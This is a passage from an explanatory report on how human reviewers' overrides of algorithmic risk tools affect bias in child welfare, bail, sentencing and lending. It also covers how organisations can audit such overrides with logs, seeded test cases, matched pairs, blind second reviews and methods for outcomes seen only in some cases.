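| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

With workers involved, the gap in investigations was less than half what the tool alone would have produced. But the gap was almost the same before the county had a tool, so the workers may have kept deciding much as they had before. The gap also isn't necessarily unjust, because children in one group may face more danger. We can't tell from the data whether the workers or the tool chose better, because the answer reversed when the researchers corrected the figures.

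The workers' reasons for disagreeing did not mention race. A post with the same title by GroupLens, a research lab, quotes one worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on a family's situation now. If Black parents in the county are more likely to have an old criminal record, discounting such records will narrow the racial gap whether or not the worker intends it. Discounting something more common among white parents would widen the gap.

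Workers can also limit a tool's influence by ignoring it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports of maltreatment. Caseworkers tended to discount scores that differed from their own view, often because they thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. The study found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. If reviewers respond this little to scores, they limit the damage from a biased score but also keep a fair one from correcting their own bias.

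A randomised trial suggests that people and a tool can each offset the other's bias. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of child-protection workers. For a random set of families, the team could consult a risk score. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk. With the score, teams investigated both groups at similar rates.

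The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, and concluded that workers probably prevented disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. The result for Black children is uncertain because the trial included only 170 of them and some comparison groups had as few as 23, so the true gap could be far from 60 points. The teams also had an advantage over the European professionals because they could read the current allegation and discuss it.

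### Race and age in court

Judges' use of risk tools has had less favourable effects on racial gaps. Kentucky's bail judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Albright (2023) found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, and that judges varied in how closely they followed them.

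That variation can widen a racial gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points in one county and has no effect in another. The first county has 80 of the state's 100 white defendants and 20 of its 100 Black defendants. The statewide rate then rises by 16 points for white defendants and 4 points for Black defendants. According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), regional differences of this kind largely explain the increases in racial disparity that early bail studies found.

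Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which in the early 2000s introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison, which judges followed in fewer than half of cases.

The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, though the researchers could not rule out a 12 per cent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. But the racial gap grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

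The judges' departures from the recommendations affected groups of defendants differently. Among defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation of leniency, judges spared about 16 per cent from jail or prison anyway, but Black defendants were 3 percentage points less likely to be spared. There was no significant racial difference among those with low scores. Judges were also 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23, whose age raises their risk scores.

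Stevenson and Doleac calculated what would have happened if judges had always followed the score. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it actually rose by 4. The racial gap would have grown by 3.7 points, though that estimate shrank when the researchers assumed short jail terms for some defendants instead of none. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants, but it may have protected Black defendants by less than 3.7 points, or not at all.

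Whether leniency towards young defendants was a mistake depends on the purpose of the sentence. Judges have long regarded young people as less blameworthy, and a prediction of reoffending does not take blame into account. Favouring white defendants over others with the same score has no such justification.

Another sentencing study, by Ho, also found that effects differed by group. Tulane University reports that AI recommendations reduced judges' usual leniency towards women, but that when the AI recommended alternatives to prison, judges misapplied its advice by race. An audit that checked only gender would have recorded an improvement.

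### When a fairer prediction leads to a less fair decision

Leaving race or gender out of a system is a common way to make its predictions fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show how this can make outcomes less fair when a person makes the final decision.

Suppose a manager has to predict how applicants will score on a test. Group A averages 70 and group B averages 68, but the manager believes A scores 10 points higher. A system that ignores group membership predicts 69 for everyone. This prediction corrects the manager's estimate of the overall average but gives no information about the difference between the groups, so the manager adjusts it to about 74 for A and 64 for B.

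If the system instead makes a separate prediction for each group, the manager can learn that the difference is small. In the model, the gap in the manager's final predictions is, on average,

gap = (1 − *w*) × believed gap + *w* × true gap

where

*w* = *m*τ² / (σ² + *m*τ²)

Here *m* is the number of past cases in each group, σ² is how much individual scores vary, and τ² is how unsure the manager is about each group's average. If each group has 16 past cases, σ² = 100 and τ² = 25, then *w* is 400/500, or 0.8. The gap is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 points.

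| | System decides alone | Manager decides with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction ignores group | 0 | 10 |
| Prediction uses group | 2 | 3.6 |

The version that ignores group membership would do better in a test of the system alone, but it leads to the larger gap once the manager is involved. In this example, it also makes the manager less accurate.

Gillis and colleagues' preliminary experiment gives the model some support. Its 1,241 participants guessed people's scores in a maths test after seeing the average for similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower overall, although women had done better. The gap disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women. It apparently arose because participants misjudged how education and maths scores were related for each gender, not because they had a low opinion of women as such.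 Among men and women of similar age and education, the separate averages made the gap larger, in women's favour.

The model applies to people who hold a mistaken belief and are willing to correct it. Better information will not change a manager who prefers group A. The law may also forbid the employer from using group membership in a prediction. The model also assumes that the person exaggerates a difference that exists in the data. In the European experiment, however, professionals already favoured women and the generic system favoured men, so including gender replaced one bias with the opposite one.

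### Small gaps at several stages

*Cumulative bias* is disparity that grows as a case passes through several steps, or as decisions affect later data and judgments. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job with a four-stage hiring process, and group B passes each stage at 93 per cent of group A's rate.

| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | B's rate as a share of A's at this stage | B's rate as a share of A's so far |
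|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI screens applications | 400 | 372 | 93% | 93% |
| Online test | 200 | 173 | 93% | 86% |
| Interview | 100 | 80 | 93% | 80% |
| Manager's final choice | 50 | 37 | 93% | 75% |

US guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of *adverse impact*, which is a disadvantage to a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Every stage in the example easily passes this four-fifths test, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply, and 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 is about 0.75. If every stage only just passed, at 80 per cent, group B's overall rate would be 41 per cent of group A's.

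This arithmetic doesn't show how often biases compound across real employers' hiring stages. A later stage might partly reverse the effect of an earlier one. If the AI is too strict with group B, the members of B who get through will be stronger on average and should do better in the interview. An interviewer who passes both groups at the same rate may then look fair while judging group B too harshly.

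Combined decisions can show a disparity even when separate tests of each step find none. Suppose the lending desk approves a loan only if both the system and the officer favour it. When the bank tests them separately on 100 salaried staff and 100 market traders, each favours half of each group. They favour the same 50 salaried staff, but they rely on different facts about the traders, so only 25 traders are favoured by both. The bank therefore approves 50 per cent of salaried staff and 25 per cent of traders.

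*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that components that are each fair on their own can form an unfair whole, and that components that look unfair can sometimes combine into a fair one. An auditor therefore has to examine how the system's and the reviewer's decisions coincide in the same cases.

An unfair stage can also go unnoticed when the overall result is fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required employees to pass a written exam before it would consider them for promotion to supervisor. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54 per cent), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80 per cent). The agency then promoted 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (23 per cent) and 35 of the original 259 white candidates (14 per cent). It argued that this final result showed it had not discriminated.

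The US Supreme Court rejected that defence by five votes to four. The law protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so promoting other Black candidates did not help those the exam had excluded. The agency could still defend the exam by showing it was related to the job. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it did not change the statute or overturn the ruling.

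*Teal* matters for overrides because reviewers may compensate for a system's bias against a group by favouring other members of that group. This can equalise the totals without helping anyone the system wrongly rejected. However, failing the exam in *Teal* disqualified candidates outright, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat a score that reviewers can override.

### Decisions that feed later decisions

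Bias can also accumulate when an organisation uses its past decisions to train a system. The child-protection tools in Allegheny County and in Grimon and Mills's trial both predict whether a child will enter foster care, which is partly the authorities' decision. If the authorities have been quicker to remove children from some kinds of family, a system trained on their records may rate similar families as riskier.

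Suppose an agency covers two neighbourhoods, each with 100 families, ten of which have a serious problem. It investigates 40 randomly chosen families in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second, and finds four problems in the first and two in the second. A system that counts recorded problems per family will give the first neighbourhood twice the risk score. If the agency divides its next 60 investigations in proportion to the scores, it will again investigate 40 and 20 families and find about four problems and two. The new data will seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. If the agency instead investigates the higher-scoring neighbourhood first, all 60 investigations will go there.

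Counting problems per investigation would reveal the mistake, because the rate is one in ten in both places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses a similar loop. In its mathematical model, software can keep sending police back to the same areas regardless of true crime rates, because police record more crime where they patrol.

Overrides can also start such a loop. If loan officers keep refusing market traders whom the system would approve, the next version will have fewer loans to traders to learn from. If the bank trains it to imitate the officers' decisions, it will learn to refuse traders too.

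People can also learn a bias from a system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The first participants answered "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. An AI trained on their answers said "sad" about 65 per cent of the time. New participants then judged each set before seeing the AI's answer. Over time, these initial judgements moved towards "sad".

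In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, AI influenced participants more than other people did in the same kind of task, and participants often did not realise how much it had affected them. Asking reviewers to decide before they see a recommendation may therefore not keep their judgment independent for long, because they remember earlier recommendations. However, participants' own judgments improved when they worked with an accurate AI.

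People can keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute asked participants to classify images for an imaginary medical diagnosis with help from a system that made a systematic error. When the help ended, participants went on making the same error. They were not doctors and the task was new to them, so they had little experience to help them resist the system's mistake.

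Similar learning is harder to find in the field. Grimon and Mills found no clear evidence that using the score changed how workers handled families without one, though their data could not rule this out. Virginia's judges appeared to use their risk score less over time. Field studies have shown that systems affect reviewers' decisions and that reviewers' overrides can change disparities. But the full loop, in which a system learns bias from people and then makes people more biased, has so far appeared mainly in laboratories and mathematical models.

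## What should be recorded and measured to audit the joint process?

A bank has to record each step of a lending decision as it happens. If it keeps only the final decisions, it can't tell whether a disparity began with its lending system or with its officers. It usually can't work this out later, because the vendor updates the system, applicants' data change and officers forget why they disagreed with it.

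### What to record in each case

Logs kept for legal compliance contain some of what an auditor needs. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes an AI tool that looks for gaps in companies' compliance with the EU's AI Act. The tool checks that a log identifies the system, its version, the operator, the time, the input, the output and any risk flags, and that the company keeps the log for at least six months. An auditor could use such a log to reconstruct the recommendation, but not the officer's reasons for rejecting it. A six-month minimum is also too short for a lender, since a borrower may default in the third year.

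The lending desk needs a fuller record.

| Record | What the bank can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| System's version and action threshold | Whether results changed because of the officers or because of new software |
| Inputs at the time | Whether the system had wrong data, or had already counted the officer's reason |
| Estimated risk and recommendation | Whether the officer overrode anything, and how close the case was |
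| Why the case reached an officer | Whether the officer's cases were typical |
| What the officer saw | Whether the officer missed a warning or never received it |
| Officer's judgment before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| Extra information and its source | Whether other applicants with the same fact got the same treatment |
| Decision and officer's name | Whether a pattern comes from one officer or the whole desk |
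| Reason | Whether the officer disagreed with the estimate or the threshold |
| Time spent | Whether the officer could have read the file |
| Appeal and its result | Whether the decision stood |
| Repayment or default | Whether an override that led to a loan paid off |

The bank should save a copy of the inputs the system used, not a link to the applicant's current credit report. If the credit agency later deletes a false bankruptcy, an auditor who follows the link will see data the system never had, and a sensible override will look groundless.

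The person's judgment before seeing the AI's advice is the field that organisations are most likely to lack. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, which estimates the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Officers may have independently reached the same view in 95 of every 100 cases, or they may have disagreed in 30 and given way in 25 of those. Auditors can tell which happened only if officers record their judgment before the recommendation appears. Recording it in a random tenth of cases would be enough for many audits, and would take less of the officers' time than recording it in every case.

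The recorded reason for an override needs some detail. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data regulator's audit toolkit, advises organisations to log each override with the reason and the considerations behind it. OCC's *Fair Lending*, a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, treats frequent use of "other" or "miscellaneous" as a sign that officers have broad discretion, which they might use to discriminate. An officer may think of even a detailed reason after deciding, so the record should include the document or source behind it.

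An average review time can hide careless refusals, such as the one-click rejections that the ICO describes in hiring. If half the decisions are approvals that take nine minutes each and half are refusals that take one, the average is five minutes, which seems reasonable.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the lending desk's officers see only borderline cases, their override rate gives no information about the confident recommendations that took effect without review.

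### The core measures

The bank should calculate override rates separately for each direction, and divide by the number of recommendations that officers could have overridden in that direction:

share of refusals overturned = refusals overturned / refusals recommended

share of approvals reversed = approvals reversed / approvals recommended

It can then compare these rates between groups and between officers. Officers' rates are comparable only if the officers receive similar cases, and rates based on few cases are unreliable. An officer who overturns 15 per cent of refusals in the long run will overturn six out of 40 on average, but could overturn two or ten by chance.

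Override rates alone don't show whether anyone is reviewing properly. A careful reviewer may find nothing to override if the machine's errors leave no trace in the file. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, therefore goes too far when it argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. The paper's other indicators are more useful, including how many planted faults a reviewer catches and whether reviewers have as much time as a competent person needs.

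Where the right answer is known, the bank should measure the share of wrong recommendations that officers correct and the share of right ones that they override. It can also calculate the share of all overrides that corrected an error and the share that introduced one, but both depend on how often the system is wrong.

Finally, the bank should compare the disparity in the system's recommendations with the disparity in final decisions for the same applicants. Peng and colleagues compared errors in a similar way in their hiring experiment, using the same biographies throughout. One model alone picked 82 per cent of the real surgeons, people alone picked 61 per cent, and people with the model picked 74 per cent. The researchers also calculated such shares separately for women and men, to see whether qualified candidates of one sex were missed more often. A bank can't calculate these shares from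 its loan records because of the selective labels problem.

### An audit of 2,000 applications

Suppose the lending desk audits applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends approval | 600 | 540 |
| Officers overturn refusals | 80 of 400 (20%) | 46 of 460 (10%) |
| Officers reverse approvals | 30 of 600 (5%) | 54 of 540 (10%) |
| All overrides | 110 (11%) | 100 (10%) |
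| Final approvals | 650 | 532 |

The officers' overrides gave men 50 more approvals and women eight fewer, which widened the gap in approval rates from 6 percentage points to 11.8. Overturned refusals added 3.4 points to the gap, and reversed approvals added 2.4. An auditor who looked only at the overall override rates, 11 and 10 per cent, would find little to investigate.

The final decisions still pass the four-fifths test, because women's approval rate is 82 per cent of men's, down from 90 per cent before review. The differences in override rates are unlikely to be due to chance with this many applicants, though the same percentages could easily arise by chance with only 100 men and 100 women.

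The audit shows that the officers' step widened the gap, but it doesn't prove that they discriminated. They might overturn half of all refusals where the estimated risk is between 20 and 25 per cent, and none where it is higher. If 160 of the refused men and 92 of the refused women fall in that band, the officers would overturn 80 refusals for men and 46 for women while treating applicants with the same estimated risk alike. The bank can check this by comparing override rates for men and women within narrow bands of risk, and should do the same for the approvals that officers reversed.

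Equal override rates for men and women within each risk band wouldn't show that the overrides are fair either. If the system overstates women's risk, a woman with an estimate of 23 per cent is a safer borrower than a man with the same estimate, and officers with good extra information should overturn more of the women's refusals.

Under the OCC handbook's method, examiners next read the files and note the grounds on which officers approved men who failed the score cutoff. They then look for refused women to whom the same grounds applied and whose scores were at least as good as the worst score among those men. If an officer approved a man with a 24 per cent risk because of his rent record, and refused a woman with a 22 per cent risk and an equally good record, the bank has to explain the difference. The handbook tells examiners to be sceptical of "gut feeling". If the bank blames a strict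 branch, examiners should ask for cases showing that the branch was strict with everyone.

Officers can also treat applicants differently before the system produces a score, for example by helping only some of them document their income. To detect this, the handbook suggests comparing 50 refused applicants from a protected group who scored just below the cut-off with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it.

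The legal significance of a gap also depends on the country and the year. The regulation under the main US law on credit discrimination used to recognise liability for adverse impact, known in lending as *disparate impact*. In July 2025, the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025) bulletin told examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. A federal rule removed that liability from the regulation in July 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The complaint in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) challenges the rule as a break with fifty years of consistent practice. Treating an applicant worse because of sex or race remains illegal, so under the new rule the lending desk's gap matters mainly as possible evidence of such treatment.

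### Seeded test cases

Audits of past decisions can't show how many errors reviewers missed unless someone knows which AI recommendations were wrong. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which might cover whether reviewers have training and a stop button, with experiments that test whether their oversight works. A *seeded test case* is a case with a known right answer that an organisation places in a reviewer's normal work.

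Airports have used such tests for decades. Their software inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into a small share of passengers' bag scans. When a security officer reports a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image, so the test doesn't hide a real weapon.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more inserted images also did better in the covert tests. But the officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than for the inserted images. Seeded tests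 can therefore help identify stronger reviewers, but they can also overstate how much reviewers would catch in real cases.

Ranking individual officers takes many test images. *Reliability* here means the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. In the last half-year, it took 189, because most officers scored near the top and differed less. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 images per officer in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any officer saw in that half-year.

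The researchers found that a standard formula predicted well how reliability changes with the number of tests:

new reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Suppose loan officers each get 20 seeded cases a year and differ from one another as much as the airport's officers did at first. Then *k* is 20/93, and the reliability is only 0.33. The bank could still combine the officers' results to learn how well the desk detects errors.

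A bank also needs to seed correct recommendations. The airport's tests recorded only how many threats officers caught, so an officer who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. The share of overrides that are corrective also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an officer receives 50 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones, and overrides 30 of the wrong ones and five of the right ones. Six in seven of these overrides are corrective. But if only 10 per cent of the system's real recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrides at the same rates would make 60 corrective overrides and 90 harmful ones in every 1,000 cases. The officer may catch fewer than 60 of the errors, because people are worse at spotting things that are rare.

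Reviewers can learn to recognise tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 test images from an airport to 83 of its security officers. In about one image in six, the inserted object was visibly out of line with the other items. These images were easier, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without such flaws, officers would have missed 12.8 per cent of the inserted threats instead of 11.7. Familiarity with the test images may matter more. Scores at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from remembering old images.

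Test cases can be disguised well in paperwork too. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory tests its analysts with fictitious cases. A separate quality team invents names, birth dates and offences, chooses real addresses from online maps, and packs the evidence as the police would. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted 973 such cases. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. Disguising the tests is worthwhile because people may behave differently when they know they are being tested, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

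The lending desk could test its officers with an invented applicant whose payslips stop in March but whom the system recommends approving. The right response is clear, because the officer should at least ask about the missing income. A borderline applicant with a 19 per cent risk would make a poor test, since nobody knows the right answer. The bank would have to stop the invented application before paying out money or sending anything to a credit agency.

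### Matched cases

Seeded cases can also test for discrimination. The bank creates two applications that are identical except for a protected trait, such as sex, and randomly assigns them to different officers with the same AI recommendation. A strict officer is then as likely to receive the man's file as the woman's. The European Commission experiment also used pairs, but the applicants in each pair differed in several ways, so the researchers had to separate the effects statistically.

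Only pairs with different results help reveal discrimination. Suppose that in 100 pairs, officers approve both applicants in 60 and refuse both in 22. In the other 18, they approve only the man 14 times and only the woman four times. If officers ignored sex, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 per cent of the time. If there were only 25 pairs, and officers approved only the man in four and only the woman in one, a split at least that uneven would occur 38 per cent of the time.

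If the test finds no bias, that finding may hold only for the files the bank invented. Officers might treat men and women alike when the paperwork is complete, but phone one group more often than the other when a document is missing. A name can suggest age or class as well as sex or ethnicity, so the bank should use several names for each group.

### Blind second reviews

A second reviewer can judge again a sample of real cases that have no known answer. The EDPS distinguishes sequential reviews, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel ones, where neither knows what the other decided. Only parallel reviews give an independent opinion. In the Houston laboratory's firearms section, the second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions, but for blind checks the laboratory hides them until both have finished.

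The lending desk should also hide the system's recommendation from second reviewers in half of the sampled cases. Suppose they review 200 cases in which the first officer accepted the recommendation. They disagree with 4 per cent of the decisions when they can see the recommendation and 15 per cent when they can't. The recommendation evidently influences the reviewers, but the comparison can't show whether it improves their decisions. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right either, because both officers may hold the same mistaken belief about market traders.

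The sample has to include accepted recommendations, because these contain the errors that people missed. It also has to be large enough to be likely to include some of those errors. If 2 per cent of accepted recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no errors. A sample of 150 reduces that to 5 per cent.

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends checking a larger share of cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample includes different groups. The results then need weighting to correct for the uneven sampling. If a bank rechecks one override in two but only one accepted recommendation in 40, each accepted recommendation it rechecks must count 20 times as much as each override it rechecks.

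Second reviews usually happen after the decision has taken effect, and they don't help people outside the sample unless the bank acts on the patterns the reviews reveal. The ICO advises organisations to have a process for reopening decisions, for example when a reviewer proves to have been unreliable.

### Limits on group data

To compare groups, a bank must know who belongs to each one, but it is often not allowed to ask. Under the OCC handbook, examiners check that banks request government monitoring data, such as race, only for loans where mortgage-reporting law requires it. Banks can collect personal characteristics for a voluntary "self-test" of their compliance, but they must tell applicants why they are asking and that answering is optional. Examiners also check whether the bank keeps these data separate from its loan files. KPMG reports that US lenders have until 1 January 2028 to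 start complying with a separate federal rule on small-business lending data.

Some banks may have to estimate group membership, for example from surnames. Errors in those estimates usually make disparities look smaller. If two groups are the same size and one in ten applicants from each is assigned to the wrong group, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.

Auditors must still be able to use group data that is stored separately. The bank can give each case a code that lets a small audit team link the group data to the decision, while loan officers see only the loan file. Publishing the results in fine detail can still expose individuals. If a branch had two applicants from a minority and reports that it reversed both approvals, anyone who knows the applicants can tell that they were refused. Small groups are also hard to audit internally. If 50 of the 1,000 women belong to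 a minority and the system refuses 23 of them, a single override changes the override rate for those refusals by more than four points.

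## How can overrides be judged when outcomes are visible only for some cases?

Because of the selective labels problem, a bank eventually sees how an override turns out only when a loan officer approves someone the system would refuse. If the officer refuses someone the system would approve, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lending desk and the system recommends approving 800. The officers overturn 100 of those approvals and 100 of the refusals, so they also approve 800.

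| | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| System and officers both approve | 700 | 70 |
| Only the officers approve | 100 | 15 |
| Only the system would approve | 100 | Unknown |
| Neither approves | 100 | Unknown |

The officers' 800 loans produce 85 defaults, a rate of 10.6 per cent. Whether their overrides helped depends on how many of the 100 applicants whom only the officers refused would have defaulted. The system would have approved those applicants as well as the 700 whom both approved, of whom 70 defaulted. If 30 of the 100 would have defaulted, the system's rate would have been 12.5 per cent and the overrides helped, but if only five would have, its rate would have been 9.4 per cent and the overrides did harm. A manager who compares the officers' rate with the 10 per cent rate on the loans that both approved leaves out the refused applicants, and so may wrongly conclude that overrides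 do harm.

Angelova and colleagues write the error in the manager's comparison as a formula. For the bank, it is

selection bias = (default rate of everyone the system would approve) − (default rate of those the officers approved too)

With 30 hidden defaults, the bias is 12.5 − 10, or 2.5 percentage points. It disappears only if the officers' refusals are unrelated to who would default. By using the shortcut, the manager therefore assumes that the officers know nothing useful, when the bank wanted to find out whether they do.

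A bank can get the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the applicants its officers would refuse. If 30 per cent of them default, the bank loses half a unit per loan on average, or 50 units on a sample of 100. A court can hardly release defendants at random to see what they do. The methods below are attempts to learn from decisions that people make anyway.

### Showing the recommendation in a random half of cases

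In the Dane County bail trial, the judge decided every case but saw the tool's recommendation in only a random half. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked whether seeing it led to more or fewer needless cash bails, meaning cash bail for people who would have committed no new offence if released on a signature bond. Nobody can count needless cash bails, but the trial can still show how much seeing the recommendation changes their number.

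Suppose each half of a trial contains 1,000 people.

| | Judge sees no recommendation | Judge sees recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 600 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Let *H* be the number of harmless people in each half, meaning those who would commit no new offence on a signature bond. *H* is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because people were assigned to them at random. Every harmless person received either a signature bond or a needless cash bail. The judge therefore imposed *H* − 600 needless cash bails without the recommendation and *H* − 570 with it, which is 30 more whatever the value of *H*.

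Missed offences are visible, and they fell from 150 to 130 per 1,000 people, while needless cash bail rose by 30. If the two errors count equally, seeing the recommendation caused ten more wrong decisions. If a needless cash bail counts half as much as a missed offence, the 30 extra cases count as 15, which is less than the 20 missed offences avoided, so the recommendation helped.

An auditor can use the same subtraction to judge overrides by applying it only to people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, to see whether showing the judge the advice changed how many harmless people were spared cash bail. In Dane County, the results for these cases resembled the overall result, so the advice did not clearly improve the judge's overrides.

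The method is valid only if the recommendation affects people solely through the judge's decision. If a judge tells a defendant that the computer predicts trouble, the defendant may behave differently, and *H* will no longer be the same in both halves. The judge's decision in one case also must not depend on whether earlier cases came with recommendations. A judge who learns the tool's patterns may apply them in cases without a recommendation, which would make the tool's effect look too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this less likely.

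The definition of a right decision also depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would offend under either decision, even though it doesn't prevent the offence. That could matter a lot in Dane County, where bail decisions seem to have changed few people's behaviour.

### Why a system acting alone can only be bounded

The trial had no group in which the tool decided by itself. The tool's recommendations are known for everyone, but when the tool would have given a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is missing.

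Suppose the judge sees no recommendation, and compare the judge's 1,000 decisions with what the tool would have done.

| | Tool: signature bond | Tool: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond, no new offence | 470 | 130 |
| Judge: signature bond, new offence | 90 | 60 |
| Judge: cash bail | 90 | 160 |

The 160 people who would get cash bail either way don't affect the comparison. Outcomes are known for the 190 people who would get cash bail only from the tool. For this group, the tool would impose 130 needless cash bails and avoid 60 missed offences, a net increase of 70 errors.

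The uncertainty comes from the 90 people who got cash bail only because the judge was stricter than the tool. The tool would avoid 90 errors if none of them would offend, and add 90 if all of them would. The tool alone would therefore make between 20 fewer and 160 more errors than the judge.

The other half of the trial can narrow this range. Suppose that when the judge sees the recommendations, 600 of the 650 people for whom the tool recommends signature bonds get them, and 100 of those 600 offend. The two groups of 650 should be alike, so the unseen 90 must include at least 30 people who would not offend and at least 10 who would. That leaves 50 unknown and narrows the range to between zero and 100 extra errors.

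Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. The range is narrow if the judge seldom treats people more harshly than the system would. It can be too wide to be useful for a new system that would release many people whom judges now detain, since nobody has seen how those people behave when released. An organisation that needs an exact answer could let the system decide a randomly chosen share of cases, if the law allows it.

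### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Some organisations already assign cases almost at random. In the mid-Atlantic court, about 60 judges worked in rotation around the clock, so which judge a defendant saw depended largely on the time of arrest. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

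Suppose the lending desk also assigns applicants to officers at random. A strict officer approves 70 per cent of applicants, and 8 per cent of those borrowers default. A moderate officer approves 80 per cent and 9 per cent default, and a lenient one approves 90 per cent and 10 per cent default. Extending a straight line through these results to an approval rate of 100 per cent gives an estimated default rate of 11 per cent for all applicants, including those who were rejected.

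The bank then draws the line again using only the applicants with the safest 80 per cent of scores. Suppose the line reaches 7 per cent at full approval. An estimated 7 per cent of borrowers would then default if the bank followed the system and approved 80 per cent of applicants. The moderate officer also approved 80 per cent, but 9 per cent of those borrowers defaulted, so this officer's judgment added 2 percentage points to the default rate. The bank can repeat this step for other cut-offs to compare each officer with the system at that officer's own approval rate.

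In the court, the line reached 14.7 per cent misconduct for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the tool recommended releasing, who made up just over 80 per cent of the total. A judge who released about 80 per cent of defendants would therefore need a misconduct rate below 13.8 per cent to beat the tool.

Random assignment makes the records far more informative. When Angelova and colleagues ignored it and filled in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possibilities, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst outcomes for everyone beyond that point, at least 87 per cent of judges did worse, close to the main estimate of 90 per cent.

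The estimate can be wrong if cases are not assigned to decision-makers at random. Angelova and colleagues checked that judges on comparable shifts received defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but nobody can check the unrecorded ones. A bank whose officers serve different neighbourhoods, or whose manager gives difficult files to the best officer, could use the method only on a smaller set of cases that it does assign at random.

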